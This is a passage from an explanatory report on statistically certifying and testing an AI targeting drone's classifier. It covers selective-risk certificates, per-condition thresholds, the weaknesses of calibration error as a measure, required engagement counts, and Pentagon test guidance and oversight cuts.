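With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the limit is 0.525. Above this limit, a valid procedure must almost always refuse to certify the drone. This is the most favourable case, with no errors in familiar conditions.

The argument applies only to systems that sometimes act, since a drone that never fires makes no wrong engagements. It also does not rule out guarantees based on knowledge from outside the data. Lawal and colleagues name physical laws and a few labelled measurements from the new conditions as possible sources of such knowledge.

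### Recertification with field labels

Saeed and colleagues certify selective risk directly, with a method called Learn-then-Test. Engineers split a labelled batch in half and use the first half to propose thresholds. On the second half, they test the thresholds from the strictest to the most permissive, stop at the first failure, and keep the last one that passed. A threshold passes if the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its error rate is below the target. With no errors among $m$ accepted answers, the bound at 90% confidence is

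$$1-0.1^{1/m}.$$

To certify with 90% confidence that the drone's selective risk is at most 5%, engineers need 45 accepted answers without an error, or 77 with one. If the drone accepts only a fifth of vehicles in thick fog, 45 accepted answers require about 225 labelled vehicles. A target of 1% requires 230 accepted answers without an error. If engineers issue separate certificates for ten kinds of weather at the same confidence level, up to one may be false on average.

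In the language-model experiments, recertification on 160 labelled items from each new task gave uneven results at a target error rate of 10%. On customer requests, half of which matched none of the offered options, the larger model answered 67% of requests with an error rate of 3.5%. On financial news, the two models answered only 1.2% and 7.3% of items, with error rates of 40% and 27%. These error rates are very imprecise because they come from about 5 and 22 answers, but the certificates gave little protection on this task. At a target of 5%, usually no threshold could be certified on the original tasks alone, and the system abstained on nearly everything.

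The procedure can be applied to the drone because it uses only a score and a record of which answers were right. The error rates come from text tasks and small models, so they don't apply to the drone. The drone's labels would also have to be a random sample of the vehicles it will meet. If troops can check only vehicles near their own lines, the sample leaves out distant and hidden ones. A certificate based on data collected in fog one day also doesn't cover decoys that appear the next day.

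### Limits set by measured conditions

Engineers can do this work before deployment by setting a separate threshold for each condition that an instrument can measure. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, tried this with a fixed camera detector and conformal risk control, which limits an average loss instead of the inclusion rate. They allowed the detector to miss 20% of objects. If $\hat R(\tau)$ is the average share missed at threshold $\tau$ in $n$ labelled images from one kind of weather, the method picks the highest $\tau$ with

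$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(\tau)+\frac{1}{n+1} \le 0.20.$$

A single threshold for all weather missed 25% of objects in fog. Separate thresholds for each condition missed about 19% in fog, rain, snow and sand, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. On another dataset, a threshold set on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Thresholds set for night brought the miss rate back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

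For a weapon, false alarms are the greater danger, and a limit on misses would push the threshold toward more of them. Engineers could instead limit the share of vehicles that the drone wrongly engages. Conformal risk control would calculate this share over all vehicles, including those on which the drone holds fire. If the drone engages 20% of all vehicles and 1% of all vehicles are wrongly engaged, one engagement in twenty is wrong. Certifying selective risk (the share of engagements that are wrong) for each condition fits the firing rule better.

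Taylor and colleagues assume that images within each condition are exchangeable and that the system knows which condition it is in. Their attempts to recognise the weather from the camera alone did not isolate fog. A drone would therefore need separate measurements of visibility and range, and a record of its sensor mode. Four visibility bands, three ranges and three sensor modes make 36 combinations. Certifying all of them for a risk of 5% would take 8,100 labelled vehicles, at 225 per combination. Using wider bands would reduce that number, but it would also apply one threshold to both easy and hard images.

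The tested combinations form the drone's operating envelope. The drone holds fire outside that envelope or when an instrument fails, even if the network's confidence score is 0.999. This rule does not depend on the network, and engineers can check the instruments separately.

An operating envelope based on measured conditions fails when the measurements miss something that affects the model's accuracy. A visibility sensor on the drone can report clear air while fog covers the road below, so the drone would apply its clear-weather threshold to vehicles whose wheels it cannot see. A newly painted truck or a better decoy changes none of the readings, and an opponent who knows the envelope can wait for good weather to deploy the decoy.

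## What calibration error can and cannot show in operational tests

To approve an operating envelope, testers need evidence that the drone's scores are reliable in every condition inside it. Researchers most often report expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between score and accuracy. An unreliable network can still have a low ECE if errors in different weather cancel out or if the test produces few high scores.

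### Errors that cancel

Take a test in which every answer has a score of 0.90, with three clear-weather images for each foggy one. If 98% of the clear-weather answers and 66% of the foggy ones are right, overall accuracy is

$$0.75\times 0.98 + 0.25\times 0.66 = 0.90.$$

ECE is zero because the scores are 24 points too high in fog and 8 points too low in clear weather, and these errors cancel across the test images. With equal numbers of clear and foggy images, accuracy would be 0.82 and ECE would be 8 points, so the result depends partly on when the flights take place.

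Calculating ECE separately for each condition shows the size of the gaps between confidence and accuracy but not their direction, because ECE uses absolute values. A network that scored every answer 0.80 and was always right would have an ECE of 20 points, and the drone would never fire. If the same ECE came from overconfidence, the drone could make many wrong engagements.

### Small samples and the choice of bins

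Chance alone makes ECE too high. If a perfectly calibrated network gives $n$ answers a score of $p$, the expected gap between score and accuracy is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,p(1-p)}{\pi n}}.$$

Measured calibration error tends to overestimate the true error on small tests, because chance alone creates a gap between accuracy and confidence. Even for a perfectly calibrated network, this gap averages about 7 percentage points for 20 answers scored 0.8, and 0.7 points for 2,000 answers. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) points out that the overestimate can differ between models, so a buyer who compares two networks on a small test may pick the one with worse calibration.

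Evaluators also choose how many groups, or bins, to sort the scores into. If a perfectly calibrated network gives 200 answers scores close to 0.8, its ECE will be 2.3 points on average with one bin and about 7 points with ten bins of 20 answers each.

Wide bins cause the opposite error. Suppose half the answers in a bin from 0.90 to 1 have a score of 0.91 and are right 97% of the time, and the other half have a score of 0.99 and are right 93% of the time. The average score and the accuracy are both 0.95, so the gap is zero. If the evaluator splits the bin at 0.95, both halves have a gap of 6 points, and the overconfident half contains all the answers the drone would act on. Many evaluators use 15 bins of equal width, the highest of which begins at 0.933 and so mixes answers on both sides of the drone's threshold. Placing a bin edge at 0.95 avoids this mixing.

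*Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) calls the two effects statistical bias and binning bias. In simulations, *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the number of bins that minimizes bias grows with sample size. The simulations measured bias against a known true calibration error, which testers do not have.

The choice of bins matters most when ECE is low. On the synthetic data in *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026), ECE varied by up to 2 percentage points as the number of bins ranged from 5 to 50. That difference is minor for the paper's network, which had an ECE of about 43%, but it could determine whether a network with an ECE of 3% passes a test.

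*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) states that, without assumptions, no method can reliably estimate the underlying calibration error from a finite sample, so changing the bins cannot remove this limit. A network whose accuracy alternated between 100% and 60% at almost identical scores would give the same test results as one that is right 80% of the time at all those scores. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2022) shows that tests can detect miscalibration only if accuracy changes smoothly enough with the score. Smoothness is probably a mild assumption for the drone.

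### The few answers above the threshold

ECE averages over all scores, but the drone acts only on answers that score at least 0.95. Suppose 950 of 1,000 answers score below 0.95 and are perfectly calibrated. The other 50 have an average score of 0.97, but only 77% of them are right. This 20-point gap affects only 5% of answers, so ECE is 1 point, even though 23% of the drone's actions are based on wrong answers.

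The maximum calibration error would show the 20-point gap, but it is very sensitive to chance. If a perfectly calibrated network has ten bins of 20 answers each, all scored about 0.8, the largest gap still averages about 16 points. *Socrates Loss* (2026) leaves the measure out because sparsely filled bins can dominate it.

A low ECE also doesn't show that the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, as the earlier example of a network that always answered "military truck" illustrated. This is most misleading in easy tests. If the drone's network is right 98% of the time on a sunny test range and gives every answer a score of 0.98, ECE is zero. The threshold never stops it there, and won't stop it in fog either if the scores stay at 0.98. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns about deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high.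 *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) adds that when scores bunch together, ECE mainly reflects overall accuracy. If all the scores are close to 0.98, ECE is roughly the difference between 0.98 and the accuracy.

### What other measures repair

**Debiased estimates** calculate how much random variation in each bin's measured accuracy would raise the average gap, then subtract that increase. For 20 answers with a score of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.75, this reduces the gap from 5 percentage points to 1.3. Early versions drew many random samples to estimate the increase, and *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) replaces the sampling with a faster direct calculation. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* calls its own correction for the ordinary ECE a heuristic.

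Smoothed estimates avoid bin edges by calculating accuracy at each score from all the answers with similar scores, giving the closest ones the most weight. *V-ECE* (2026) also avoids bins, and it guarantees a bound on the calibration error in one direction, which earlier estimators of the same quantity do not. With either kind of estimate, errors in clear weather can still cancel errors in fog.

**Hypothesis tests** check whether the gaps are larger than chance would explain. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes as popular in medicine, compares the expected and observed numbers of outcomes in each bin. If 14 of 20 answers scored 0.8 are right, where 16 would be expected, the bin contributes

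$$\frac{(14-16)^2}{16}+\frac{(6-4)^2}{4} = 1.25,$$

well within the usual limit of 3.84 for a single bin. If 140 of 200 are right, the figure is 12.5, and the tester rejects calibration. Lee and colleagues' own test has a version that tries several numbers of bins, so the tester does not have to pick one.

These tests assume that the network is calibrated until the data show otherwise. That is the wrong starting assumption for a weapon, and it makes a small test easy to pass. With 20 answers scored 0.8 and a true accuracy of 0.7, the calculation above would detect this miscalibration less than a quarter of the time. A confidence interval for the calibration error is more useful, because testers can require its upper end to lie below a limit. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) provides one for a version of ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy.

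**Proper scoring rules** also respond to ranking. In the example of errors that cancel, the squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) averages 0.090. A network that scored its clear-weather answers 0.98 and its foggy answers 0.66 would average 0.071, although ECE is zero for both networks. But 0.090 means little on its own, because some of it comes from uncertainty that no score can remove. The average also has the same dilution problem as ECE.

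**Calibration by condition** keeps errors in different conditions from cancelling out, but it needs a lot of labelled data. The 36 combinations of visibility, range and sensor mode in the earlier operating envelope would require 10,800 labelled vehicles, with 15 bins per combination and 20 answers per bin. Even then, chance alone would produce an expected gap of 7 points between confidence and accuracy in a bin at 0.8 confidence.

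### How many engagements a test needs

Selective risk at the drone's actual firing threshold is a better measure than calibration error for deciding whether to approve a weapon. It is the error rate on the predictions that would lead the drone to fire, and it requires no bins. Testers can measure it without firing by flying the drone past known vehicles and recording each decision to engage.

If the true risk is $r$, the chance of $n$ independent engagements without an error is $(1-r)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below $r$, testers need this chance to be at most 0.05, so

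$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)}.$$

For a risk of 1%, that is 299 engagements without an error. Any error raises the number:

| Risk to rule out | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

A good drone can easily fail such a test. If its true risk is 0.5%, half the permitted level, it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 engagements without an error. Testers can allow for this by planning a longer test that permits a few errors, but they have to fix the number of engagements and the number of permitted errors beforehand. If they keep extending a failed test until it passes, the 95% confidence no longer holds.

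Each number in the table applies to one condition. If only 30 of 299 error-free engagements took place in fog, the test rules out only risks above 9.5% in fog. Ruling out risks above 1% in each of the 36 combinations takes 10,764 engagements, and ruling out risks above 0.1% takes nearly 108,000. At a coverage of 0.20 in thick fog, getting 299 engagements takes about 1,500 vehicles.

### Frames from the same flight

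A camera can record 300 frames in seconds, but they are not 300 independent trials. If frames come in runs of $m$ and the errors within a run have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of trials is about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

For 300 frames in runs of 30, with a correlation of 0.5 between frames in the same run, the effective sample size is 300/15.5, or about 19. If no frame contains an error, a tester who treats all 300 as independent concludes that the risk is below 1%, but 19 independent trials support only an upper limit of about 15%.

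Longer runs hardly help. At a correlation of 0.5, a run of 30 frames is equivalent to 1.94 independent trials, and no run, however long, is equivalent to more than 2. Reaching 299 independent trials therefore takes at least 150 separate passes. The correlation is also hard to measure in a test without errors, because such a test provides no information about how errors cluster. The cautious choice is to count each pass over a vehicle as one trial, although passes over the same vehicle on the same day may also share errors.

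Even weak correlation matters when runs are long. In the simulated-arena experiment, Argüello Ron and colleagues had 11,413 patches from 72 real photographs, about 158 per photograph. The width of a confidence interval shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the threefold widening in that experiment means the patches were only as informative as about a ninth as many independent ones. By the formula above, a correlation of only 0.05 would be enough to cause this.

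### ECE as a screening figure

These weaknesses are reasons not to approve a weapon on the basis of a low ECE. A very high ECE is much easier to interpret. *JUCAL* (2026) describes the measure's limitations but notes that very high values do indicate inaccurate uncertainty estimates. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models* keeps ECE because it is easy to interpret and allows comparison with earlier work.

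Large calibration errors also depend less on the evaluator's choices. Argüello Ron and colleagues' patch classifier had an ECE of about 40%, and changing the number of bins from 5 to 30 made little difference.

For the drone, testers could start with a few hundred labelled images from each condition and compare the measured ECE with what chance alone would produce if the network's scores were accurate. To estimate the chance figure, software keeps the scores, randomly marks each answer right or wrong with the probability its score gives, and recalculates the ECE many times. If the measured ECE is far higher and the scores are too high, there is no point in running 299 engagements in that condition until engineers have repaired the network. If the measured ECE is low, testers still have to run the engagements and count the results.

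### What the Pentagon tells its testers to measure

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the procedures for operational tests of weapons and other systems that use AI. It requires test strategies to include metrics "such as accuracy, precision, and recall" and to explain how testers will derive other metrics for the particular system. It does not specify a calibration measure, sample size, or maximum error rate.

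The manual is stronger on test data. Testers need an independent dataset that the developers never see, including examples unlike the training data, to check performance in changing conditions. The manual also suggests measuring how closely the test data match the environment of use and requires a plan for monitoring changes after fielding. A test that followed this guidance would probably expose a network that fails in fog, even if nobody calculated its ECE.

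Precision, the share of positive answers that are right, could also largely replace selective risk. If "positive" means a decision to engage, selective risk is one minus precision. But testers have to calculate precision at the firing threshold and separately for each condition, which the manual does not state explicitly.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025), a companion guide for earlier stages of testing, lists much the same classification metrics, along with measures that combine precision and recall. Its section on these metrics does not mention calibration either. It warns that a wrong metric can do more harm than none, and gives the example of a model that is almost always right because it always predicts no terrorist attack. When the guidebook appeared, the armed services had not published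 procedures for validating machine-learning models.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends simulations that automatically vary lighting, weather, terrain and sensor noise, and software that searches for conditions in which a system's behaviour changes sharply. These methods are good for finding the limits of the drone's operating envelope, but they cannot replace the 299 engagements, because a search that deliberately picks difficult cases does not measure the error rate in ordinary use.

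### The operational test office in 2026

The manual came from the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees testing of major weapons independently of the programmes that buy them. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (May 2025) ordered cuts to functions it described as redundant or non-essential.

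GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for Congress, found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list, down from 265 the year before. Staff told the auditors they had to cover more programmes, some in fields they did not know, and that weapons with undocumented shortfalls were now more likely to reach troops.

The exact size of the cuts is unclear. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites the audit as showing that authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) also puts the loss at nearly 100. But a table in the GAO report lists posts totalling only 89 before the cuts and 30 afterwards, rising to 45 by January 2026.

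New weapons that use AI may well go through the Pentagon's faster purchasing route, which gets the least oversight. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports that the oversight office's list included only 15 of about 110 programmes on that route in February. The separate office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts that month, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

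These figures are not evidence that any particular weapon went untested, since the armed services run the tests themselves. But because the manual lets each programme choose its own confidence measures, it takes an experienced reviewer to notice that a test pooled results from different weather conditions or counted individual frames as trials. Outsiders have also lost their main way to check the tests. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the office has removed all its public reports from its website.
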